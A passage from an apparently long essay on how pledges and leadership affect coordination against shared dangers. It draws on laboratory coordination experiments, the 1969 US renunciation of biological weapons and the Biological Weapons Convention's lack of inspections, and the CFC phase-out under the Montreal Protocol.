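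Groups of four without a leader earned an average of 0.69 per player per round, slightly less than the 0.70 that anyone could secure by choosing 1. The average was 0.74 with a randomly appointed leader and 0.80 with a volunteer, though volunteers did not do significantly better than appointed leaders. Groups with leaders improved with practice, and in the final round they earned 0.83 with an appointed leader and 0.86 with a volunteer, compared with 0.69 for groups without one. Leaderless groups of three earned 0.89 in that round, so having a leader helped about as much as having one player fewer.

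Followers did respond to a good example, choosing 5.5 on average after a leader chose 7, compared with 3.0 in leaderless groups of four. Part of that gap could arise because leaders choose 7 more often in groups that are already doing well. But there was also a gap in the first round, before any group had a history, when followers averaged 5.2 after a leader chose 7 and leaderless groups averaged 4.2.

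A leader's good example could rescue a group that had failed. In 37 groups with leaders, the lowest number chosen was 1 at some point. Twelve of these groups later reached a minimum of 5 or more, each time after a leader chose 6 or 7. No leaderless group recovered that far.

The leaders were often the ones who held back, choosing 7 in only about a third of rounds and 1 in about a quarter. Their caution is understandable, because a leader who chooses 7 needs every follower to choose at least 4 just to match the 0.70 guaranteed by choosing 1. Randomly picked leaders who chose 7 earned 0.64 on average, while their followers earned 0.81. Volunteer leaders who chose 7 earned 0.82, and their followers 0.95. Choosing 7 thus benefited the followers more than the leader, and sometimes left the leader worse off than choosing 1. Some groups stayed at 1 for all ten rounds even though their leaders chose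 7 several times.

Cartwright and colleagues mention work in progress by Coelho, Danilov and Irlenbusch on groups of ten, each led throughout by the member with the highest test score. These groups did well from the start and continued to do so if everyone could see the lowest number from previous rounds, but declined if they could not. A leader's example may lose its effect when followers cannot tell whether others are following it, which is a reason to verify the whole group's conduct as well as the leader's.

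Experimenters at the University of Nottingham later ran a harsher version of the game. If all four members of a group chose the top effort of 40, each earned 240 points, and if all chose zero, each earned 200. Anyone who chose 40 while somebody else chose zero earned nothing. A player who chose 40 therefore risked 200 points to gain another 40, and needed to be at least 83 percent sure that all three others would do the same. In some groups a leader chose first, and in others the leader only suggested a number before everyone chose at the same time.

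By the tenth round, the lowest effort was still above zero in 9 of the 28 groups that had a leader from the beginning, compared with 3 of the 35 groups without a leader. In 27 groups that had a leader only after ten rounds had ended in failure, average effort rose briefly, but the lowest effort was back at zero in all 27 by the twentieth round.

The Nottingham experiment also showed why, by having followers state in advance how they would respond to every number the leader might choose or suggest. Many said they would match it, but a sizeable minority said they would choose zero regardless, and one such person is enough to waste everyone else's effort. Given those answers, even a leader who cared only about average earnings did best by choosing zero. If the harm follows the weakest-link rule exactly, a careful company would be in a similar position when one rival will cut corners whatever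 anyone else does.

### Promises before play

The Nottingham followers matched a leader's actual choice more closely than a leader's suggestion. They had reason to, because leaders who suggested a positive number chose a lower one themselves about 44 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment that Cartwright and colleagues recount, a leader read out a prepared appeal for high numbers after the second round. The appeal worked in groups of two but not in groups of ten.

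Promises can work better when everyone makes them. In an experiment in Vienna, students in groups of ten each had 20 tokens and decided how many to put towards preventing a loss of €15 to every member. Under the weakest-link rule, the group escaped the loss only if each member contributed at least 15 tokens. With no communication, 30 percent of groups succeeded. The students then moved into new groups, without learning how the first round had gone, and each posted a non-binding pledge for the others to see. This time 90 percent of groups succeeded, and 77 percent of students contributed exactly what they had pledged.

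A theoretical model suggests that the content of a message also affects whether others should believe it. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011), each player privately knows how costly its effort is. If players can say only whether their costs tend to be low or high, they cannot all be honest in equilibrium. A plausible reason is that a player who claims low costs encourages the others to do more, without any loss to itself. If players can state their exact costs, however, honesty is an equilibrium. The group then settles on the level that suits its highest-cost member, and no player gains by exaggerating. A company's general declaration that it takes safety seriously is closer to the vague message, since every company would like its rivals to believe it.

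### When nobody knows how much is enough

The students in Vienna did so well partly because they knew exactly how much they had to contribute. In other versions of the experiment, the computer drew the required contribution at random from a known range, and players learned the amount only after contributing. The table shows the average chance of success when everyone could post pledges. Under the summation rule, success depended on the group's average contribution, so generous members could make up for stingy ones.

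| Required contribution per person | Weakest link | Summation |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 15 tokens | 90% | 60% |
| Somewhere from 14 to 16 | 46% | 74% |
| Somewhere from 10 to 20 | 15% | 50% |

Even slight uncertainty about the requirement halved the success rate under the weakest-link rule, while the differences under summation were small enough to be due to chance. Average contributions under the weakest-link rule barely changed with uncertainty, so the drop in success came from the few people who gave the least. When the requirement was known, nobody gave less than 10 tokens. With the widest range of possible requirements, 5 percent of people gave nothing, and 40 percent of groups were certain to fail because at least one member gave less than the lowest requirement in the range.

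Pledges still helped a little when the requirement was uncertain, raising the chance of success from 2 to 15 percent, but only about half of the students gave exactly what they had promised. For many dangerous technologies, nobody knows how much care is enough. If firms and states behave similarly to the students, a pledge that sets a clear limit, such as not to test a particular weapon, should be easier for others to match than a pledge to be as careful as the danger requires.

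Earlier experiments had found that uncertainty ruins cooperation under the summation rule too; in one, the success rate fell from 80 to 7 percent. Broken promises may explain the difference. In a closely related experiment, players contributed only about half of what they had pledged, perhaps because several practice rounds had shown them how little pledges meant.

### Starting small, and tipping the rest

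In 2006, the economist Roberto Weber tested whether large groups coordinate better if they start small. He began with small groups, which found it easy to coordinate, and gradually added members who knew the group's history. Some of the large groups built this way kept up high levels of effort, unlike groups that started out large. For safety pledges, this favours starting with an agreement among a few actors and admitting others once it has a record, rather than appealing to everyone at once.

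Tipping is a different way for a few actors to change what the rest do, and it works through self-interest instead of trust. The idea comes from Kunreuther and Heal's theory of interdependent security, which they applied to airlines in 2003. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still load a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't screen. Once that airline screens too, screening is worth more to all the others.

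For a catastrophe that strikes everyone once and costs each actor L, complete protection at a price cᵢ is worthwhile for actor i only if the price is less than the direct value, pᵢ × Q, times that loss:

cᵢ < pᵢ × L × Q

Suppose four companies would each lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. One has a 30 percent chance of causing it and can eliminate that risk for 280. The other three each have a 10 percent chance and can eliminate it for 75. If no company is protected, protection is worth 219 to the dangerous company and 57 to each of the others. This is less than its price in each case, so none buys it, and the total risk of catastrophe is 49 percent.

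If the dangerous company protects itself anyway, protection becomes worth 81 to each of the others, more than the 75 it costs, and they all follow. The pledge directly removes 22 percentage points of risk, and its effect on the others removes the remaining 27. Once the others are safe, the first company's own protection is worth 300 to it, more than it paid. If one of the three safer companies goes first instead, its protection removes less than 6 points, and nobody follows.

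This tipping depends on a narrow margin. At a price of 85 instead of 75, the three would not follow the dangerous company's example. At a price above 100, no amount of care by others could persuade them, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Tipping of this kind also requires large risks. If all four probabilities were a tenth as high, the dangerous company's pledge would make protection only 3 percent more valuable to the others, instead of 43 percent, and would tip only companies already on the verge of acting.

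### From students to firms and states

Laboratory experiments are good at isolating causes. The same students, playing for the same payoffs, failed in groups of 16 and then succeeded in fixed pairs, so their characters and understanding cannot explain the difference. The results are therefore decent evidence about the direction of the effects: more actors make coordination harder, visible examples help somewhat, and a history of failure is hard to escape.

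These experiments are poor evidence of how large the same effects would be outside the laboratory. A student in Texas could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in about two hours. The players were anonymous and had identical payoffs, and in most of these games they could not talk. Companies and governments know each other by name, deal with each other for years, and can negotiate, inspect, sue or retaliate, which should make coordination easier. But coordination is also harder for them because they disagree about how serious a danger is, bear unequal costs in avoiding it, and have no experimenter to announce the lowest level of care after every round.

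The experimenters also set the payoffs and can make coordination as hard as they like, as the contrast between Kent and Nottingham shows. Some reviewers of this research call coordination failure common, while others expect it to be the exception both in the laboratory and outside it. In most of these games a lone leader's extra effort was wasted, but where harm is a matter of chance, an actor that leads without followers still removes some risk.

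The experiments are least informative about which game firms and states are playing. The payoff rule ensured that the Texas, Kent and Nottingham players did best by choosing high effort if everyone else did. A company that would rather cut corners even when all its rivals are careful faces the reactor problem at a price of 110, and evidence about how students learn to trust each other is of little use in predicting what that company will do.

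## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the treaty without inspections

In November 1969 the United States moved first, as the volunteer leaders at Kent had, except that its main rival could keep its own choice secret. President Richard Nixon announced that the country would give up biological weapons, including those meant to disable rather than kill, and would limit its biological work to defence. Nixon's *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) presented this as one of several disarmament initiatives, but the pledge was unilateral and unconditional.

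Nixon treated chemical weapons differently on the same day. The United States promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but it kept its stocks so that it could retaliate. The promise held only as long as the enemy also held back. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), the internal order that put the decisions into effect, replaced the term "chemical and biological warfare" with separate references to a Chemical Warfare Program and a Biological Research Program. It also allowed research into offensive uses of biological agents where defence required it, an exception that caused trouble decades later.

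The announcement had not settled the status of toxins, which are nonliving poisons made by living organisms. Officials disagreed about whether they counted as chemical or biological weapons. Nixon renounced them too in February 1970. An army still growing bacteria for their toxins would have looked much like one still making biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, a review of a history of the American programme, recounts that the United States then destroyed its whole stockpile over about three years.

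### Why Washington gave the weapons up

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird recommended a review of the chemical and biological programmes in April 1969, partly because he expected criticism of them, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The criticism had already begun. Thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah the year before, and American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Nixon complained in his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969) that there had been no such review for over 15 years. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, and his staff ran the review over the summer and autumn, and it reached the National Security Council on 10 November.

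In public, Nixon stressed that biological weapons could have massive and uncontrollable consequences, including global epidemics. Inside the government, their low military value mattered at least as much. The weapons acted slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter or answer an attack. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that he would never use germs and would reply to a germ attack with nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff nevertheless wanted to keep an offensive capability.

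Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued instead that biological weapons could be a cheap means of mass killing, and that it was not in the United States' interest to show poorer countries how to make them. On this view, the American programme endangered Americans even if no American ever used the weapons or let anything escape, because others would learn from it.

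State Department historians write that the announcement was also meant to help persuade the Senate to ratify the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The Senate took another five years, mostly because of a dispute over whether the protocol covered tear gas and herbicides.

Because the weapons had little military value, no later president had much reason to break the pledge. But their low value also made the pledge ambiguous to the Soviets. Officers who agreed that germs were useless in war could conclude that their own country should stop too, while those who thought the weapons valuable had grounds to suspect that the Americans secretly agreed and were lying.

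### A treaty about purposes

Britain, which no longer had an offensive programme, had submitted a draft treaty in July 1969. Earlier negotiations had always dealt with chemical and biological weapons together, but Britain wanted to ban biological weapons first because that looked easier. Nixon endorsed the aims of the draft in his November statement. The Soviet Union opposed separating the two kinds of weapon until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States.

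Leitenberg (2014) told a House committee in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Jonathan Tucker and Erin Mahan, who studied Nixon's decision for the National Defense University, say the draft never provided for on-site verification. Either way, the treaty signed in April 1972 had no inspectors.

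The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in March 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons. It bans agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. This wording covers future agents as well as known ones, but it means the same culture can be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends to do with it.

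A treaty member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which became the treaty's depositaries, could each veto any action there. A permanent member of the Council that cheated could therefore block a case against itself.

The unilateral pledge probably made this weak treaty easier for Washington to accept, because the United States was already destroying its weapons and gave up nothing more by signing. The pledge also left it with no weapons to trade for inspections, although there is little sign that Moscow would have accepted inspectors on any terms in 1972.

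### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty's signing, the Central Committee of the Soviet Communist Party approved a massive expansion of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which dated from 1928. From 1975 the programme violated international law. By Leitenberg's account it comprised 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and a new organisation, Biopreparat, which was civilian in name only. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), an article on Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's standard history of the programme, reports that it employed tens of thousands of people at its peak.

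In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 68 people downwind. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant and raised the matter with Moscow, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect the site. People abroad continued to take the Soviet explanation seriously for more than ten years.

The outbreak also shows how the type of harm can vary within a single programme. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, so the deaths stayed local, and each anthrax plant adds to the total danger. An escaped virus that spreads easily would have put every country at risk, including the United States, which had renounced biological weapons about ten years earlier.

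The concealment began to fail in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. According to Kremlin papers published by Hoffman (2010) in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, the Soviet Foreign Ministry proposed in January 1990 to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information about biological weapons. Dmitri Yazov, the defence minister, objected that an exchange would contradict all earlier Soviet denials. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day.

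The British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest that May. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, then wrote President Mikhail Gorbachev a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from this that Soviet officials were lying to each other as well as to foreigners. Between May 1990 and July 1991, British and American leaders and diplomats raised the matter with Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as fifteen times, without success.

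Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had breached the treaty by running an offensive programme, and promised to abolish it. The officers who had run it kept their posts. In Leitenberg's view, Yeltsin seems to have thought a decree would be enough, and later lost interest. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials again said the programme had been purely defensive.

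### Why the pledge did not change Soviet conduct

The simplest explanation is that Soviet leaders did not believe the American renunciation. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, writes that former weapons scientists all remembered compulsory briefings by the KGB, the security service, which told them that the United States still had an offensive programme and that their country needed one too. The KGB claimed that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and private companies.

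The United States had tried to make its renunciation credible. Foreign and American journalists watched the destruction of the stockpile, and in August 1972 a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were being converted into cancer laboratories. This was close to what Patton and Podvig now call demonstrative verification. Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Tours could show only that nobody was making weapons in the buildings visited, and no number of them could rule out a secret programme elsewhere in a country that large.

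American intelligence made the problem worse. Since 1965 the FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they also sent messages through a double agent telling the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. Leitenberg writes that the rest of the government did not know about these messages, and that the deception stopped by mid-1971, after the National Security Council and the CIA had found out.

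In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat and a historian of the Cold War, raised the possibility that false reports planted by American intelligence contributed to a Soviet decision in January 1973 to intensify work on biological weapons. He identified one of the channels for these reports as Dmitri Polyakov, a general in Soviet military intelligence who secretly worked for the Americans.

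Historians disagree about how much damage the deception did, and Leitenberg's own statements appear to conflict. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called it "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history and thought it might have reinforced an existing belief that the Americans had never stopped. They also suggested that it may have led the Soviet Union to expand its anthrax programme. But two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by interviews with Soviet officials and scientists, the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. The two positions are compatible if the false reports influenced what the Soviet Union built without affecting its decision to build weapons at all.

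The documentary evidence is thin. There is no reference to the American deception in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, but those papers date from at least 15 years after the decision, so the absence is weak evidence. Soviet intelligence also never found the supposed American programme, which is a better reason to doubt that disbelief drove the Soviet one. If fear of a hidden American arsenal had been the main motive, two decades of fruitless searching should have weakened it. Zilinskas considers it certain that senior intelligence officers had enough information to know that the Americans had stopped, though they may not have passed it on.

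The Soviet Union had several motives for its new weapons programme that did not depend on whether the American pledge was true. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to modernise Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind the West after the state suppressed genetics for decades. Former colleagues say he remarked that the Central Committee would give nothing for ten medicines but would fully support one weapon. The quotation may not be accurate, but most of the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed regarded him as the person who did most to win political support for the programme.

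Ovchinnikov's main ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against officers who thought biological weapons ineffective, and unnecessary for a country with a growing nuclear arsenal. Zilinskas thinks the American renunciation may have strengthened these officers' case, since the Americans had given up the weapons partly for the same reasons. The renunciation did not decide the Soviet debate, however. Smirnov probably answered that the American closure was a trick. Verification would have helped the sceptics rebut that claim, and the American deception can only have hurt them.

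The Politburo left most decisions about weapons to the military, and the General Staff was worried about China as well as the United States. Brezhnev, who was negotiating better relations with Washington, reportedly assured colleagues in 1971 that large military programmes would continue in the meantime. This suggests that the Soviet leadership was closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt, because it wanted the weapons whether or not the Americans had them and would benefit from a treaty that only the other side kept. If so, even a fully credible American pledge would probably not have stopped the programme. This conclusion is tentative, because the Soviet documents on the decision are still secret and the scientists who later talked were not senior enough to have seen them.

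### What inspectors would have to find

A ban on biological weapons is unusually hard to verify because much of the equipment is dual-use, serving peaceful and military purposes equally well. A plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. The quantities that matter are small, so there are no large installations like missile silos for satellites to photograph. Living material can also be regrown, so a state can destroy its stock and replace it later. The Soviet programme relied partly on plants kept ready to start production if war approached, and an inspector visiting in peacetime might have found only spare capacity.

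Staff can also clean up a site before visitors arrive, and hidden biological work seldom leaves a detectable trace outside the building. The clearest trace of the Soviet programme was the deaths in Sverdlovsk. Secret production of ozone-depleting chemicals, by contrast, releases gases that scientists can detect in the atmosphere.

Defensive research can also be hard to distinguish from weapons work, because testing a vaccine or a detector may require the agent itself. Two governments can do identical work and sincerely suspect each other. Keeping a ban on research in the treaty would have removed some of this ambiguity, but it would also have prevented some of the work that protects people from disease.

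### Visits to Russia, and from Russia

British and American experts first visited Soviet biological sites in January 1991. According to Hoffman, they came away more suspicious. The visits gave both governments a reason to keep pressing the Soviets, though they did not prove a violation.

In September 1992, after further defections, Russia, Britain and the United States issued a Trilateral Statement promising access to each other's sites. Teams visited non-military facilities in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States, including commercial pharmaceutical plants. The three countries never agreed on rules for visits to military laboratories. Leitenberg blames Russian negotiators, who he says dragged out the talks until they ended in 1996. Three Russian defence ministry laboratories were still closed to outsiders when he testified in 2014.

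Laboratories gave foreigners access more readily when it brought in money. American and European programmes paid to convert former Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work. The foreigners who ran these programmes could see what the laboratories were doing, and Leitenberg accepts that the work there was legitimate from then on. The scientists needed salaries and had little left to hide. The defence ministry was less open because it had its own budget and, possibly, secrets it still wanted to keep.

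### The protocol that failed

The members of the convention began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities and allowed an international body to visit some of them and investigate suspected violations.

In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected the draft and said that amendments could not save it. The American negotiators argued that it would not catch cheats, who could leave a secret laboratory off their declarations or clean it before a visit. They also feared that inspectors would learn too much about defensive studies and confidential business information, which the National Security Archive lists as the American concerns. The Archive notes that scientists and arms-control analysts widely criticised the decision.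 American pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies had a great deal to lose if their methods leaked, so inspections were riskier for the United States than for a state with no such industry.

Supporters of the protocol argued that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not claim that inspectors would find every hidden programme. A false declaration would itself be a violation, so a defector or a satellite image could expose a breach even without proof of what the government intended to do with its equipment. Supporters could also cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, under which inspectors visit commercial plants and follow rules that protect trade secrets.

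The Soviet case supports the American claim that a determined state can hide a weapons programme from visiting inspectors, but Iraq showed that inspections can also succeed. In 1995 UN inspectors established that the Iraqi government had run a secret biological weapons programme. They had far wider powers than the protocol would have given anyone, because Iraq had accepted those powers after losing a war. The protocol would probably not have exposed the Soviet programme by itself. The United States objected that the system was imperfect, but the alternative was to have no system at all.

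Weeks after the rejection, journalists revealed that the United States had been running secret biological defence projects. The American Prospect's *Sidebar to “The Invisible Enemy”* describes one in which the CIA built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet because it feared somebody was selling the design. Many experts thought such experiments broke the spirit of the convention, if not its letter. The American government called them defensive, and Nixon's order of 1969 had allowed defensive research. But because the convention permits or bans work according to its purpose, the secrecy made the American position harder to defend.

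Other governments also objected to the draft, and some may have been glad to let Washington take the blame. At a conference that December, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the meeting broke up without agreement. The formal talks on verification never resumed.

### The talks since 2022

The convention's complaint procedure had its first full test in 2022. After invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. A meeting of the treaty's members reached no common conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council for an investigation. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The United States, in its compliance reports, assesses that Russia has an offensive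 programme today. There is no body that both sides trust to settle either accusation.

In December 2022 the members nevertheless agreed to set up a working group on strengthening the convention. The group may consider compliance and verification and propose legally binding measures, so governments could officially discuss verification for the first time in two decades. It decides by consensus, and in December 2024 it failed to agree even on creating two less contentious bodies, one to promote international cooperation and the other to review advances in science.

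President Donald Trump unexpectedly revived the subject in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2025, when he promised to lead an international effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain how it would work. Software might well help analysts find suspicious patterns in scientific publications, trade records and satellite images, and decide where inspectors should look, but it could not get inspectors into a closed laboratory. Governments would also have to agree on whose system to use and what data to give it, and they would have to accept its findings even when these were unwelcome. The earlier talks failed over largely the same issues.

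The working group was supposed to finish by the end of 2025 if possible, but did not. Its final deadline is the convention's next review conference, due no later than 2027. More than half a century after the signing, the convention still has no inspectors, and its support unit in Geneva has a very small staff.

### What the renunciation achieved

The most certain result of the pledge is that one of the two largest biological weapons programmes in the world ended. After the early 1970s, no American weapons plant could have an accident like the one at Sverdlovsk, and no president could order an attack with germs the country no longer had. This direct benefit did not depend on Soviet good faith. Nobody can reliably quantify it, but the Sverdlovsk deaths are evidence that such plants posed a real risk even in peacetime.

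An actor that abandons a dangerous technology still has to guard what it knows. Meselson's hope that others would learn less from America was only partly fulfilled. The United States stopped adding to knowledge about offensive weapons, but it also published or declassified many technical reports on its old programme. The Federation of American Scientists notes that Soviet designers appear to have copied from them. The American government reclassified many of the reports in 2001, far too late to recall the copies.

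The pledge also helped bring about the treaty, though the British draft came first. The ban would probably have failed if the United States had kept an active arsenal. Today more than 180 states belong to the convention, and no government openly claims a right to biological weapons.

The norm had some effect on the Soviet Union, even though the country broke it on such a scale. Soviet leaders went to great lengths to hide their programme. Zilinskas explains that they classified it more highly than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal, so that even in the General Staff only a few people knew of it. The norm thus kept the weapons out of open military planning, though it did not keep the programme small.

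The ban also gave outsiders grounds for complaint when evidence finally appeared. Without it, Pasechnik would have revealed just one more secret Soviet weapons programme, and the British and American ambassadors could not have protested that the Soviets had broken a promise. Their pressure helped bring about Yeltsin's admission and the conversion of the Biopreparat laboratories, but by then the Soviet Union had collapsed and some twenty years had passed since the American pledge.

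## Ozone: early bans, a chemical maker's change of mind and a treaty with trade penalties

Damage to the ozone layer adds up across emitters, so one country's cut always helps a little. But countries are still tempted to leave the cuts to others, because a country that gives up a harmful chemical bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with the rest of the world. Even so, a few countries' partial restraint eventually became a ban that every country accepted.

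The ozone layer is a region of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, would damage it. Manufacturers used these gases in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam because they are stable and do not burn. That stability also lets them survive until they drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine that destroys ozone. CFCs do the same damage whichever country releases them. The two main kinds, CFC-11 and CFC-12, last roughly 50 and 100 years, so preventing the release of a tonne has a lasting benefit.

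### Four countries give up the spray can

In the mid-1970s the United States made nearly half of the world's CFCs, and more than half of American use went into spray cans. Sales of these cans fell before any national law restricted them. Customers had read about the ozone warnings, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its products. The federal government banned nearly all CFC spray cans in 1978, with exceptions for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. Sweden, Canada and Norway brought in similar bans over the next few years.

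The bans were cheap to obey. Hydrocarbon propellants such as butane cost less than CFCs, and some brands switched to pumps and roll-on sticks.

Even so, the other large producers adopted only weaker limits. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut its use of CFCs in spray cans by 30 percent from the 1976 level and to add no production capacity. Its factories were running well below capacity, so they could still increase output a good deal. European governments thought the science unproven, and the British and French also had large chemical exporters to protect. By the mid-1980s the Community had overtaken the United States as the largest producer.

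According to the industry's own survey, which left out the Soviet Union and China, production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from about 810,000 tonnes in 1974 to about 610,000 in 1982. By 1987 it had risen back to about 800,000 tonnes.

Production recovered because the bans applied only to spray cans, and demand for CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning and foam kept growing. The rebound was not displacement, since nobody abroad began making the spray cans that Americans had stopped buying. Still, between 1975 and 1986 producers made roughly 1.6 million tonnes less than if output had stayed at its 1974 level, a reduction equal to about two years' production. The four governments did not cause all of that reduction, since consumers had started to switch without them and a recession also reduced demand.

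A treaty was still hard to agree on after the early bans. When governments began negotiating controls in the early 1980s, each side proposed what it had already done. The countries that had banned CFC spray cans proposed that everyone else ban them too, while the European Community proposed a limit on production capacity like its own. In March 1985 they signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

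### DuPont's change of mind

In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health. The promise did not depend on what rivals did, and DuPont would judge the evidence itself. The company looked for substitutes for several years, then largely gave up around 1981, when new American regulation had begun to look unlikely.

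DuPont changed its position in two steps. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and it supported international limits on CFCs but still opposed a full phase-out. In February 1988 three US senators asked it to honour its old promise, and on 4 March its chairman refused, writing that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. On 15 March a large scientific panel organised by NASA reported that ozone had already thinned over populated northern latitudes and that CFCs were largely to blame for the hole over Antarctica. Nine days later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

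The simplest explanation is that the scientific evidence persuaded the company. That fits the timing in 1988 very well, but it fits 1986 less well. British researchers had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, but its cause remained in dispute until aircraft flew through it in the late summer of 1987.

Expected regulation better explains the first step. A lawsuit by an environmental group had put the US Environmental Protection Agency on a timetable to decide on new CFC rules by 1987. American producers had already lost most of their spray-can business to a national ban that did not apply to European competitors, and they did not want that to happen again. If limits were coming anyway, they were better off with a treaty that also bound their rivals. The American ban may thus have had more influence abroad through the companies it hurt than through its example to other governments.

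Others suspect that DuPont simply saw a profit. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argue that regulation suited its commercial strategy. CFCs were an old product with thin margins that many firms could make, whereas substitutes would sell for several times the price and only companies with large research budgets could develop them. CFCs also brought in only about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, so it could afford to give them up. But profit may not fully explain the decision, because DuPont had no finished substitute in 1986 and had shelved its research for five years. Its British rival ICI brought out the main replacement for refrigerators at about the same time, so any advantage DuPont had was over smaller producers.

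The explanations are compatible. The prospect of regulation probably moved DuPont to accept limits, the 1988 findings made its refusal to go further impossible to defend, and the hope of selling substitutes made both decisions easier. A company with no substitute to sell might have interpreted the same evidence very differently.

DuPont's 1988 pledge went further than the treaty governments had signed six months earlier, which only required them to halve CFC production. The pledge was also credible, because DuPont was the largest producer and was telling its customers to prepare for the end of its own product. In 1990 governments agreed to a complete phase-out in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. New evidence of ozone loss also drove these decisions, so it is uncertain how much DuPont's pledge contributed.

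### How the Montreal Protocol works

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It first froze CFC production and consumption at their 1986 levels and then cut them by half in stages. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay compliance by ten years. These limits might have achieved no more than the Community's capacity limit if countries could have ignored them. Several other provisions addressed that risk.

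The first was a threshold that kept the protocol from binding anyone until at least 11 countries, together accounting for at least two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Ratifying early was therefore a conditional pledge, like the American states' compact on presidential electors, and a careful country did not have to cut alone while the largest users waited. The protocol passed the threshold easily and took effect in January 1989.

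A threshold cannot make countries willing to act. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, points out that the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also had one, with little effect on behaviour. In 1992 the European Union proposed a carbon and energy tax on the condition that other rich countries adopt the same one, and before Kyoto it offered a 15 percent cut in emissions on similar terms. The other countries declined both times. Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised unconditionally to cut emissions by 20 percent by 2005, and none of them did.

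Unlike Kyoto, the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with non-parties, the countries that had not joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, and later had to stop exporting to them as well. According to Brack, who studied the trade rules, members also had three years to list products, such as refrigerators, that contained the controlled substances. Members that did not object to the list then had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that it kept to the protocol's limits.

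China and India had contributed little to the problem, but they planned to make hundreds of millions of refrigerators, so their growth could have undone everyone else's cuts. In 1990 the treaty's industrialised members created a fund, now called the Multilateral Fund, to pay the extra costs that poorer members would incur by switching to substitutes. They set its first three-year budget at $160 million and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members agreed in November 2026 on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

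Treaty members must report their production, imports and exports every year. If the figures show a breach, or another member complains, the case goes to an Implementation Committee of ten countries, which looks for the cause and suggests a remedy. Some countries report themselves, because the usual first response is technical help. The full meeting of members takes the important decisions and can, as a last resort, suspend a country's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member. In July 2026 the members still had to settle some of the committee's membership at an extraordinary meeting, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026).

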